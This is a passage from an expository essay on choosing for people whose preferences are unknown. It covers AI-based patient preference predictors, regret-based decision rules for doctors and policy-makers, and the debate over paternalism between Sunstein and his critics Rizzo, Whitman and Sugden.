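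Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, that is strong evidence that he would too. Rid and Wendler suggested that surrogates could take such a prediction into account, or that doctors could follow it unless a surrogate objected. In their strictest version, doctors would follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it went against the patient's values.

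Researchers may not learn S's own preference however much data they collect about other people. In one national survey of 1,311 Americans, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose researchers asked every adult in the country about S's condition and found that exactly 75% would refuse the feeding tube. If they predicted that S would refuse, there would still be a one-in-four chance that they were wrong, and they could not reduce that chance by surveying more people.

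Knowing more about S could help. Suppose that in every 100 people, 20 are devout and 80 are not, with these preferences:

| | Would refuse the tube | Would want the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Devout | 5 | 15 |
| Not devout | 70 | 10 |

Predicting that everyone would refuse the tube is right for 75 people in 100. Predicting that devout people would want it and that others would refuse it is right for 85. If S isn't devout, the chance that she would refuse rises from 75% to 87.5%, but she may be one of the 10 non-devout people who would want it. Researchers could divide people further by age, education and experience of illness, but each division leaves fewer people in S's group to learn from, and a group defined by everything about her would contain only S.

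### A language model trained on one patient

Earp and his co-authors propose using S's own records instead. Their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor would start with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers would then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller collection of text by or about one patient, such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about imaginary illnesses. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by repeating the medical records more often during training.

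Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what S would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved in the decision. It might predict that she would want to keep the feeding tube even if most women like her would not.

The proposal remains largely untested. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and most of the same colleagues write that they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest thing to a test is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), where Starke and colleagues used other machine-learning methods. Two of the developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the idea of a personalised predictor.

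Researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One version of their program used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

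That is modestly better than guessing that everyone would want CPR. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, which used one wave of the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of 1,469 older adults said they would want it. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

In the same survey, only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving CPR outside a hospital, and people who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A program that predicted everyone's answer perfectly would therefore repeat some people's mistakes, just as an outsider would repeat the misinformed buyer's mistake by renewing the bicycle insurance.

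Language models have had mixed results in tests. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of each patient's choices between treatments, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. The same researchers used 605 artificial kidney patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time when given one of a patient's earlier choices and 80.0% when given five. A statistical model generated these choices, so real patients may be less predictable.

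Simpler programs have sometimes predicted people's choices as well as language models, or better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's moral judgements about which patient should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to consistently improve their predictions of the rest, but a small program trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to pick one of the two patients. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) found that language models with access to people's written explanations predicted their choices no better than a formula that added up weighted features of each option. Both studies were about sharing organs among other patients, so the results may not apply to decisions about one's own treatment.

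None of these tests used a real decision about a patient who had lost the ability to decide. Such a test would be hard to design, because often nobody recorded what the patient wanted, and she can't confirm a prediction while she is unconscious. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Researchers would predict these people's preferences from older data and compare the predictions with what they say.

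Even then, some people would change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. If 30% of patients reversed their answer to a question, a program that matched every patient's earlier answer would be right about only 70% of the later ones.

### Whether to use a predictor

Critics of the original predictor object that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. If doctors removed S's feeding tube because most women like her would want them to, they would not be acting on anything S had ever thought or said. Earp and his colleagues designed the personalised version partly to answer this objection.

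Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised version doesn't solve the problem. If S's records show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them and see when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning discards that context. If the records don't show this, the model will rely on patterns from other people's writing. It might infer from her taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films that she would refuse life support, and give that answer in a style that sounds like hers. Marchegiani proposes a search program that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, leaving S's family and doctors to interpret them.

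Her argument works best when the records contain either a clear statement or nothing relevant. Often they will contain many weak clues. For example, the invented cancer patient's past choices showed roughly how much he minded the side effect, but only when taken together. Someone has to combine such clues, which a list of quotations doesn't do. Relatives could try, but their mistakes are the reason for building a predictor. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model given interview transcripts predicted people's attitudes almost as consistently as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that this model had the transcripts in front of it and had not been fine-tuned on them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the proposed design would work. Only a direct comparison could show whether relatives or a model would combine the clues better.

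Other critics want patients to make more of these decisions in advance. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, point out that an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would accept, is direct evidence of what she wants. They also argue that her deliberate choice gives the directive a moral authority that even a perfectly accurate prediction would lack. Earp and colleagues agree that a patient's explicit instructions should come first. But many people never write a directive, and the directives people do write are often too vague to settle the decision at hand.

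The two approaches could work together. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a predictor draft a directive while the person can still correct it. If the draft wrongly said that S would refuse a feeding tube, she could cross that out. Her corrections would also reveal some of the predictor's mistakes before anyone relied on it.

Some patients care who decides as well as which treatment they get. If S would rather her husband decided, even though he might be wrong, letting a more accurate program overrule him would go against one of her preferences. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) discusses a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9% wanted a predictor to be part of the process if they lost capacity and 15.2% did not. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*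 reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea, but many thought surrogates should determine how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny patients expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

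## Choosing for someone, or letting them choose, when their preferences stay unknown

A doctor may have looked at her patient's past choices, questioned him and spoken to his family, and still not know whether his d is 0.05 or 0.40. She can't say which treatment is best for him, but someone has to choose, and she may still be able to say who should, based on how well each of them is likely to choose. If he would pick the better treatment nine times in ten and she could only guess, he should choose, even if she never learns which treatment was best.

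Manski and Sheshinski study this question for whole populations. A policy-maker can impose a mandate, which gives everyone in a group the same option, or let each person choose. They assume that everyone has stable preferences but may fail to act on them, that offering extra options costs nothing, and that one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. (Whether the policy-maker has any right to interfere is a different matter.)

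### How bad each mistake is, and how often people make it

Under most policies, some people end up with an option that isn't their best. For each person, Manski and Sheshinski multiply the regret (the lost utility) from each option by the chance that she ends up with it, then add up the products. The policy's regret is the average of these totals over the population, and the best policy is the one with the least regret.

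Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a d of 0.05 and half have a d of 0.40. The policies then compare as follows:

| Regret | d = 0.05 | d = 0.40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for everyone | 0 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Surveillance for everyone | 0.035 | 0 | 0.0175 |
| Free choice, right 60% of the time | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Free choice, right 80% of the time | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.0105 |

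Mandating surveillance gives patients an average utility of 0.8775. If each patient has a probability a of picking his better treatment, free choice gives a man with d = 0.05 an expected utility of 0.895 + 0.035a, and a man with d = 0.40 an expected utility of 0.79 + 0.07a. The average is 0.8425 + 0.0525a, so free choice is better than mandating surveillance if a is above two-thirds. Asking patients for their preferences was worthwhile only if their answers were right more than two-thirds of the time. The threshold is the same because a doctor who follows a patient's answer gives him the treatment he would have chosen.

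The threshold depends on how much patients differ. If nine in ten men had a d of 0.40, mandating surveillance would be wrong for only one in ten, and its average regret would be 0.0035. Free choice would do better only if the men chose correctly about 95% of the time.

Knowing how often people choose well isn't enough, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that in one hospital, 80% of the men with d = 0.40 and half of the men with d = 0.05 choose well. In a second hospital, half of the men with d = 0.40 and 90% of the men with d = 0.05 do. Patients in the second hospital make fewer mistakes (30% against 35%), but their average regret is higher (0.01925 against 0.01575). The first hospital should let its patients choose, and the second should mandate surveillance.

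Manski and Sheshinski complain that research on how people choose has recorded many mistakes but seldom measured how much worse off they leave people. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes for fighting a disease, and their choices varied dramatically with the wording. But every programme had the same expected result, 200 survivors and 400 deaths, so anyone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would have lost nothing by switching.

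### When a mandate wins and when it can't

If people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, free choice can't beat the best mandate. Suppose 60% of the men in each group have surgery because the surgeon's office is nearer the hospital entrance. Average utility is then 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.8775 = 0.867, a weighted average of what mandating surgery and mandating surveillance would achieve. A weighted average can't exceed the larger number, so mandating surveillance is better. Manski and Sheshinski prove that the best mandate does at least as well as free choice for any number of options.

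They also consider people who choose their best option with a given probability and otherwise choose independently of their preferences. Perhaps some people always choose well and others never think about it, or perhaps everyone has occasional lapses. What people do when they aren't thinking then matters as much as how often it happens. If inattentive patients toss a coin, half of them get the right treatment, so free choice does better than the mandate as long as more than a third of patients are attentive. If inattentive patients all have surgery, more than half of patients must be attentive for free choice to do better. If they all have surveillance, free choice does better however few patients are attentive, because the inattentive ones get what the mandate would have given them.

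Other people may think carefully but misjudge how good an option would be for them. If nobody misjudges any option's utility by more than a certain amount, nobody can lose more than twice that amount, because the worst someone can do is overrate the worse option and underrate the better one by the full amount. Suppose the hospital's patients are never wrong by more than 0.03. A man with d = 0.40 will always choose surveillance, because it is 0.07 better for him and his errors can add up to at most 0.06. A man with d = 0.05 might wrongly choose surveillance too, but the mandate would have given him the same treatment. Free choice therefore can't do worse than the mandate, and does better if even one man with d = 0.05 chooses surgery. The policy-maker can work this out without knowing each patient's d, but she needs to know how large their errors can be.

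### What average results leave open

A policy-maker may learn little from trials about how well free choice would work. Suppose treatment A succeeds for 60% of people when everyone has it, and treatment B succeeds for 50%. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. If people chose for themselves, the success rate could be anything from 10% to 100%.

The range is so wide because the trials show how many people each treatment would help, but not whether it would help the same people. These are the two extreme cases for a group of 100:

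| | Both would work | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Most overlap | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

With the least overlap, all 100 people succeed if they all choose well, and only 10 succeed if they all choose badly. With the most overlap, between 50 and 60 succeed, so it hardly matters who chooses.

In general, the highest possible success rate under free choice is the sum of the two trial rates, or 100% if the sum is more than that. The lowest is the sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative. The trials are therefore most informative when both treatments nearly always work or both nearly always fail. If each succeeds for 95% of people, free choice would succeed for at least 90%. If each succeeds for half, the success rate under free choice could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

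These limits allow for people who always pick the wrong treatment, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that everyone is at least as likely to pick the better treatment as the worse one. The success rate under free choice is then at least 55%, the average of the two trial rates, but could be as high as 100%. Mandating treatment A would achieve 60%, so the policy-maker still can't tell whether mandating A or letting people choose is better.

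### Guidelines that leave out what a doctor knows

Even if everyone had the same preferences over outcomes, people might know facts about themselves that a policy-maker doesn't. Manski and Sheshinski give the example of advice on preventing breast cancer in the United States. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends routine surveillance for a woman whose predicted five-year risk of invasive cancer is below 1.7%, and more aggressive care, such as more frequent mammograms, if it is higher. The tool that predicts her risk uses eight facts, including her age and how many of her mother, sisters and daughters have had breast cancer. It doesn't use these relatives' ages when they became ill or whether she drinks heavily, although her doctor may know both.

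If doctors used this extra information perfectly, leaving the decision to them could never be worse than making them follow the guideline. But since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have found that statistical formulas predict better than clinicians, often even when the clinicians have more information. Many medical authorities therefore want doctors to follow guidelines.

Manski and Sheshinski don't think this evidence settles the matter. The psychologists compared predictions of illness, but the best treatment also depends on the patient's preferences. And a doctor's prediction only has to be on the right side of the threshold to lead to the right care. Suppose 1.7% is the right threshold for a particular woman. A doctor who thinks her risk is 10% when it is 3% still recommends the right care. One who thinks it is 1.6% when it is 1.8% recommends the wrong care, but this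 does her little harm because the two options are almost equally good at that risk.

The right threshold also varies with a woman's preferences. It equals the harm aggressive care would do her if she stayed healthy, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of the care if she developed cancer. A threshold of 1.7% suits a woman for whom the benefit is about 58 times the harm. If she dreads extra tests so much that the benefit is only 19 times the harm, her threshold is 5%. The guideline will then recommend aggressive care when her risk is between 1.7% and 5%, although she would be better off without it.

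### Why the best set of options may not grow

A policy-maker can also let people choose but remove some of the options. Manski and Sheshinski use the example of an invented street to show that she shouldn't always offer more options to people who choose better.

Three people live at points −0.5, 1 and 2 along the street. The policy-maker can allow shops at 0.5 (left), 1 (middle) and 1.6 (right). Each person's loss from using a shop is the square of the distance to it. People sometimes go to the wrong shop, but they do so less often when the mistake would increase their loss more. For any fixed set of shops, the average loss falls as people get better at choosing.

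The table shows average losses calculated from these locations for four of the seven sets of shops she could allow. The first column gives the chance that someone picks the better of two shops when her loss from one would be 1 more than from the other.

| Chance of picking the better shop | Middle only | Left and middle | Left and right | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
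| 55% | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 73% | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

When people choose almost at random, the policy-maker should allow only the middle shop. When they choose slightly better, she should allow the left shop as well. At 73% she should close the middle shop and open the right one, and at 95% she should allow all three. (The paper reports a different sequence of best sets, which its stated locations don't produce, but its conclusion is the same.)

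At 73%, the middle shop is best only for the woman who lives next to it, and she would lose 0.25 by using the left shop instead. If the middle shop stayed open, the other two people would sometimes go there by mistake, losing 1.25 or 0.84 each time. Her small gain outweighs their losses only once mistakes are rare enough. So learning that people choose better than expected doesn't by itself justify offering any particular extra option.

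### Choosing by the largest possible regret

If the patient can't choose, or would choose badly, the doctor has to choose for him. Acting on his most likely preferences can lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose 60% of patients like him have a d of 0.05 and 40% have a d of 0.40. The most likely d favours surgery, but averaged over both possibilities, surgery is worth 0.874 and surveillance 0.881, because operating on a man with d = 0.40 loses twice as much value as not operating on a man with d = 0.05.

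To average, the doctor needs probabilities, but she may have no good evidence for any. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes two rules that require only a range of possibilities. Maximin picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If d could be anything from 0 to 1, a man could lose up to 0.05 by having surveillance and up to 0.25 by having surgery, so surveillance is the minimax-regret choice. If the doctor learns that his d is at most 0.2, he could still lose up to 0.05 by having surveillance but at most 0.01 by having surgery, so the minimax-regret choice becomes surgery. The maximin choice is surveillance in both cases. With d at most 0.2, the lowest possible utility is 0.88 under surveillance and 0.87 under surgery, and maximin doesn't take into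 account that surgery could be up to 0.05 better for him.

Theorists first used minimax regret for uncertainty about facts. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) explains how a computer system can use it to make decisions for a user whose utility function it doesn't know. Regret is how much less utility the user gets from the system's decision than from the best available one. The system makes the decision that minimizes the maximum regret an adversary could cause by choosing the user's preferences afterward. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on finding good options from partial information about preferences, points out that if this maximum is zero, the option is certainly best for the user.

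Otherwise, the rule gives the doctor a defensible choice without identifying the best one. Manski says that when no option dominates the rest, a decision-maker can call her choice "reasonable" but can't claim it is optimal. A man with d = 0.05 would be worse off with the surveillance that minimax regret selects for the full range, even though the doctor applied the rule correctly.

The recommendation also depends heavily on the limits she sets for d. If the lowest possible d is 0, the rule switches from surgery to surveillance when the highest possible d passes 1/3. A doctor who includes a d of 1 just to be safe will always recommend surveillance, even if almost nobody would find the side effect as bad as death. If she had good evidence that the average d was 0.10, averaging would favour surgery, by 0.91 to 0.89. For these two treatments, minimax regret gives the same answer as averaging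 would if the average d were halfway between the limits.

### Votes, new treatments and split decisions

Sometimes a policy-maker knows which option each person prefers but not by how much. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a vote on whether to replace an existing policy whose average utility is known. Suppose every patient in a ward now has a utility of 0.88, and 60% vote for a new treatment that all would receive. If utility ranges from 0 to 1, each patient who prefers the new treatment could gain at most 0.12, but each of the others could lose as much as 0.88. The largest possible average regret is therefore 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 for keeping the present treatment and 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.352 for switching.

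Minimax regret therefore keeps the present treatment unless more than 88% of patients vote for the new one. Maximin would keep it whatever the vote, because the new treatment might be only slightly better for those who want it and much worse for everyone else. Majority rule would switch to the new treatment if more than 50% voted for it, no matter how well off patients already were. The calculation assumes that every patient votes for the treatment that is best for them.

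A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Suppose a patient's d is between 0 and 0.3. He could lose at most 0.04 by having surgery and 0.05 by having surveillance, so the rule picks surgery. Then the hospital offers a new drug that kills 11% of patients and leaves the rest healthy, so it is worth 0.89 to everyone. If his d is 0.3, the drug is better for him than surveillance (0.87) or surgery (0.83), so surgery's largest possible regret rises to 0.06. The drug's is also 0.06, but surveillance's is still 0.05. The rule now picks surveillance, although nothing about surgery or surveillance has changed and nobody takes the drug. Adding a third treatment would never change how averaging ranks surgery and surveillance.

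For a similar reason, a small maximum regret in one decision doesn't mean the outsider has learned the person's preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* warns that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. A doctor who knows only that d is between 0 and 0.2 can limit regret to 0.01 by recommending surgery. If she knows only the same range at a hospital where surgery lowers the risk of death by 3 percentage points instead of 5, regret could be as high as 0.03 whichever treatment she recommends.

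A policy-maker deciding for many people can reduce the largest possible regret further by dividing them between options. For example, she may have to treat a group of unconscious patients, knowing only that their average d is between 0 and 1. If she gives them all surveillance, their average regret could be as high as 0.05. If she instead picks one in six at random for surgery, it can't be higher than 0.042, whether their average d is 0 or 1. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. However, each patient still gets only one treatment, and the group's lower average regret may not matter much to a patient who gets the wrong one.

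### Do these rules depend on value judgements?

Averaging and minimax regret both require comparing what a person would lose under one set of preferences with what he would lose under another. An outsider who uses either rule to choose for a patient therefore has to compare utilities across the preferences the patient might have, as if they belonged to different people, and these utilities have no natural common scale.

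The calculations so far follow the usual convention in health economics, giving death a utility of 0 and healthy life a utility of 1 whatever the patient's d. The doctor could instead count the harm of the side effect as 1 for every possible patient by dividing each man's utilities by his d, which doesn't change how he ranks treatments and gambles. A man with d = 0.05 then loses 0.035/0.05 = 0.7 by having surveillance, while a man with d = 0.40 loses only 0.07/0.40 = 0.175 by having surgery. If both are equally likely, averaging and minimax regret now both recommend surgery instead of surveillance. In Manski and Sheshinski's comparison, surgery becomes the best mandate, and patients have to choose correctly more than 80% of the time, instead of two-thirds, for free choice to beat it.

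Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, discuss the same problem for people who choose differently under different frames. A policy-maker who doesn't know which frame reveals a person's true preferences could weight the candidate preferences and average them, or protect the person against the worst case. Both approaches require deciding how a gain under one candidate compares with a loss under another. The person's choices can't settle this, because each choice reveals only how they rank their options in that frame. Naik and Reck argue that the comparison is very much like comparing gains and losses between different people, and they don't claim to have solved it.

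The objection that these rules contain value judgements is therefore correct. But that is no reason for the doctor to avoid them, since she has to choose between surgery and surveillance somehow, and any other way of choosing would involve a value judgement too. Manski proposes that society decide what counts as welfare and researchers establish which possibilities the evidence leaves open. This at least lets people see the judgement and argue about it. For example, people can reasonably defend the usual scale because it gives every patient's life the same weight. The alternative is much harder to defend, because it counts the side effect as equally harmful to a man who barely notices it and a man who dreads it.

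Another question of value is which attitude to risk to use when choosing for someone else. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who values every year of life equally and has to choose between losing 2 years for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years, but a cautious person might reasonably prefer the certain loss. Philosophers disagree about whether someone choosing for her may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to hers, even when they assume that the chooser knows her attitude.

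If he doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk, he can't defer to it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses a proposal to choose cautiously in such cases, and objects to applying it to future generations. Caution also doesn't always minimise the patient's maximum regret. Suppose she either weighs the 10% chance at face value, which makes the gamble as bad for her as losing 1.8 years for certain, or treats it as if it were 20%, which makes the gamble as bad as losing 3.6. If the safe treatment means losing 2 years, its maximum regret is 0.2 years and the gamble's is 1.6, so the safe treatment minimises it. If the safe treatment means losing 3 years, its maximum regret is 1.2 years and the gamble's is 0.6, so the gamble does.

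## What ignorance of preferences implies for paternalism

Suppose the doctor thinks surveillance would be better for her patient, but he asks for surgery. If she refuses for his sake rather than to save money, she is acting paternalistically. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, in the belief that it will make them better off. Governments do this when they ban a drug to protect its users, tax cigarettes for smokers' own good or make workers save for retirement.

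The doctor's difficulties suggest a general argument against paternalism:

1. What is best for a person depends on her own preferences.
2. Outsiders do not know her preferences.
3. Someone who does not know a person's preferences can't reliably improve on the choice she would make for herself.

If all three premises are true, outsiders can't reliably make people better off by interfering.

Taken literally, the third premise is false. An outsider who doesn't know how an employee feels about risk can still tell her that one health plan costs less than another no matter how much care she needs. A policy-maker who knows how often people choose badly and how much they lose can sometimes tell that a mandate would serve them better on average than letting them choose. The argument is more plausible when every option has some advantage and the policy-maker knows little about how well people choose.

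### Mill and Hayek on what outsiders know

*Hayekian behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2021) finds versions of this argument in John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. Mill held that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, partly because ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own lives. Society has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be wrong, and even a correct one may not fit the individual case, as when a doctor sends the man with d = 0.05 to surveillance because it suits most patients.

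Mill claimed that people know themselves better than others do, so showing that they often misunderstand themselves does not refute him. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) quotes Jeremy Bentham's reply to the same objection, which grants that a man may know too little of himself but adds that "of individuals the legislator can know nothing".

In a 1945 essay against governments running whole economies, Hayek pointed out that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. A factory manager may know that one machine is idle this week, or have a rough sense of how much overtime her staff would accept. She might not be able to put this into words, let alone report it to a ministry. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having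 to know why. Hayek later made ignorance the chief basis of his case for individual freedom in general.

An argument about running an economy may not apply to paternalism. Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, argues that Hayek's knowledge problem and Sunstein's are fundamentally different. One difference is that the factory manager can see her idle machine, whereas a paternalist wants to know what a person would choose if she made no mistakes, and the person may not know that herself. This makes the paternalist's task harder, but it also weakens the claim that the person already has the answer.

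### What a policy-maker would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman distinguish old paternalism from new paternalism. An old paternalist might ban alcohol because he thinks wanting it is bad, however much people enjoy it. New paternalists want to help people get what they want by their own standards. Richard Thaler and Sunstein, for example, look for choices that people would change if they had "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". New paternalists therefore accept the first premise of the argument, and the dispute is about what officials can know.

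In a later reply to Sunstein, Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, list seven things a policy-maker would need to know:

- **What people would choose without mistakes.** If someone is patient in one situation and impatient in another, she could become consistent in either direction.
- **How large each mistake is.** A tax that is too high replaces one mistake with another.
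- **What people already do about it.** A woman who eats dessert only at weekends may seem to be breaking her diet when she is following it. Others ask friends for advice.
- **How people will offset the policy.** Someone who gives up sugary drinks may eat more of something else.
- **Whether outside control weakens self-control.** People who rely on rules may get less practice at restraining themselves.
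- **How mistakes interact.** One may partly cancel another.
- **How much people differ** in all of these respects.

The fifth item is the least secure. Rizzo and Whitman support it with research that treats self-control as a capacity people can strengthen with practice, and psychologists have had trouble replicating experiments in that field.

To illustrate the sixth, suppose a student is deciding whether to revise tonight. By revising, she would lose 10 units of utility in fun and gain 12 in better marks. She has a present bias, so she counts later benefits at half their value. She is also overconfident and expects a benefit of 24. Half of 24 is 12, which is more than 10, so she revises, which is the right choice. If a well-meaning tutor corrects only her overconfidence, she will count the benefit as 6 and go out instead, leaving her 2 units worse off than if she had revised.

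People also differ in the direction of their mistakes. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of people were present-biased about money, but 37% were future-biased, giving too much weight to the future. For food, the figures were 15% and 7%. Bias varied more among people with the same education or income than it did between groups, so a policy-maker couldn't use education or income to work out who had which bias.

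A tax on chocolate shows why this matters. Suppose a bar costs $2 and does $1 worth of harm to the buyer's later health, so it is worth buying only if she would get more than $3 of enjoyment from it. Present-biased buyers count half of the harm, and future-biased buyers count one and a half times the harm. The table shows how much enjoyment each person needs to expect before she buys:

| | No tax | 50-cent tax |
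|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Unbiased | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Future-biased | $3.50 | $4.00 |

The tax makes present-biased people choose correctly, but it makes everyone else skip some bars they should have bought. Suppose that 15 in every 100 people are present-biased, 7 are future-biased and the other 78 are unbiased. If enjoyment is evenly spread and the government gives the revenue back, the best tax is only the average mistake, (15 × 50 − 7 × 50)/100 = 4 cents. Any tax above 8 cents does more harm than good.

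So the policy-maker can improve the average result without knowing each buyer's preferences or biases, but she does have to know how common and how large the biases are. If she had read that people are present-biased and assumed that everyone is, she would have chosen 50 cents and made people worse off. The example supports Rizzo and Whitman's (2009) conclusion that no one should presume that the new paternalism improves welfare, but not the stronger claim that the new paternalism never does.

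### Sunstein's five questions

Sunstein accepts that officials know little about what people want, and proposes that officials learn from people who choose under good conditions. He suggests five questions, and Rizzo and Whitman object to each. An employer deciding whether to enrol staff in a pension plan by default could start with three of these questions.

She could look at the choices of employees who aren't affected by the default, as Goldin and Reck did. Rizzo and Whitman reply that following a default isn't always a mistake. An employee may reasonably treat it as advice from someone who knows about pensions, or accept it to save herself trouble.

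The choices of well-informed employees may be a poor guide for her, because people who understand finance tend to earn more, which makes saving easier for them. A low-paid employee might understand the plan perfectly and still need the money now. Rizzo and Whitman also find it circular to rely on informed choices, because which information is relevant depends partly on what the person wants.

Or she could make everyone choose actively, so that nobody ends up in the plan through inertia. People could still make every other kind of mistake, and Rizzo and Whitman point to a Wikipedia page that lists more than 175 kinds. The length of the list proves little, since most of these mistakes may not affect a choice about pensions.

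The fourth question is what people choose when they are free of a particular bias, such as unrealistic optimism. The objection, as with the tutor, is that removing one mistake can make a choice worse if another mistake was offsetting it. The fifth is what people choose when they consider everything relevant and pay enough attention. Rizzo and Whitman answer that attention is always limited, and that an analyst who dislikes someone's choice can always say the person wasn't paying enough attention.

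These objections show that none of the five questions is enough alone. Sunstein had said it would be best to ask all five, and that the answers are a guide only if the people who choose under good conditions are otherwise like the rest. His critics complain that he then asks readers to assume this. However, an employer can partly check it. If low-paid employees who understand the plan and must make an active choice mostly join, that is better evidence about other low-paid employees than the employer's own guess, though some of them will still be exceptions.

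### Do car buyers want to save fuel?

Sunstein's main example is a rule that makes manufacturers sell more fuel-efficient cars. Under President Obama, the US Department of Transportation projected that such rules would bring $633 billion in benefits over 15 years, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. Drivers could already save this money by buying more efficient cars. If they choose not to because they would rather have a faster or larger car, the rule takes away something they value more than the savings.

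Rizzo and Whitman cite an experiment in which Allcott and Knittel gave car buyers clear information about fuel costs and made them pass a quiz on it. This had no significant effect on which cars they bought. The buyers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, distrusted the information, or forgotten it by the time they bought a car.

Sunstein's (2021) reply to his critics, *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, relies on a different study. After the official fuel ratings of some car models were corrected, buyers behaved as if $1 of future savings was worth only 15 to 38 cents to them. Sugden suggests that they may have trusted their own experience of similar cars more than the ratings. Sunstein finds this clever but untested, and warns against inventing a good reason for every apparent mistake. He thinks the evidence supports his view that buyers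 neglect fuel costs, but admits it isn't conclusive.

Neither study can settle the question, because both measure what buyers did and the dispute is about what they wanted. Settling it requires an assumption about which mistakes people make, as with the tea drinker. Without evidence either way, Sunstein presumes that an apparent mistake is a real one, and his critics presume that the person had a good reason.

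Sunstein concedes that he didn't address his critics' list of knowledge problems, saying that this was not his purpose. But he finds their scepticism dogmatic, because some cases are easy. If he buys an apple thinking it is an orange, he has made a mistake, and nobody needs a theory of preferences to see it. Rizzo and Whitman had already criticised a similar example of his, in which a man buys the more expensive of two identical radios. They say the man's choice is obviously irrational only because Sunstein has stipulated that the radios are the same to the man. A real shopper may see a difference that an observer misses.

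The employees with dominated health plans are close to a real case of the two radios, because researchers could check that the plans covered the same care instead of assuming it. Easy cases therefore exist outside textbooks, but an outsider has to be able to confirm that the options don't differ in some other way that matters to the person. That is harder with cars, which differ in dozens of ways.

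Rizzo and Whitman also argue that a policy-maker needs to know more before imposing a mandate than before setting a default. If she enrols an employee by default in a pension plan that doesn't suit him, he can leave it, but a driver can't buy the car he wants if a mandate has removed it from the market.

### Helping someone reach a goal, or choosing it for them

Sunstein gives satellite navigation as an example of help that people welcome. The device needs the driver's destination, but not her reason for going there, and it doesn't suggest a better destination. Similarly, a means paternalist interferes to help a person achieve something she already wants, while an ends paternalist decides what she should want.

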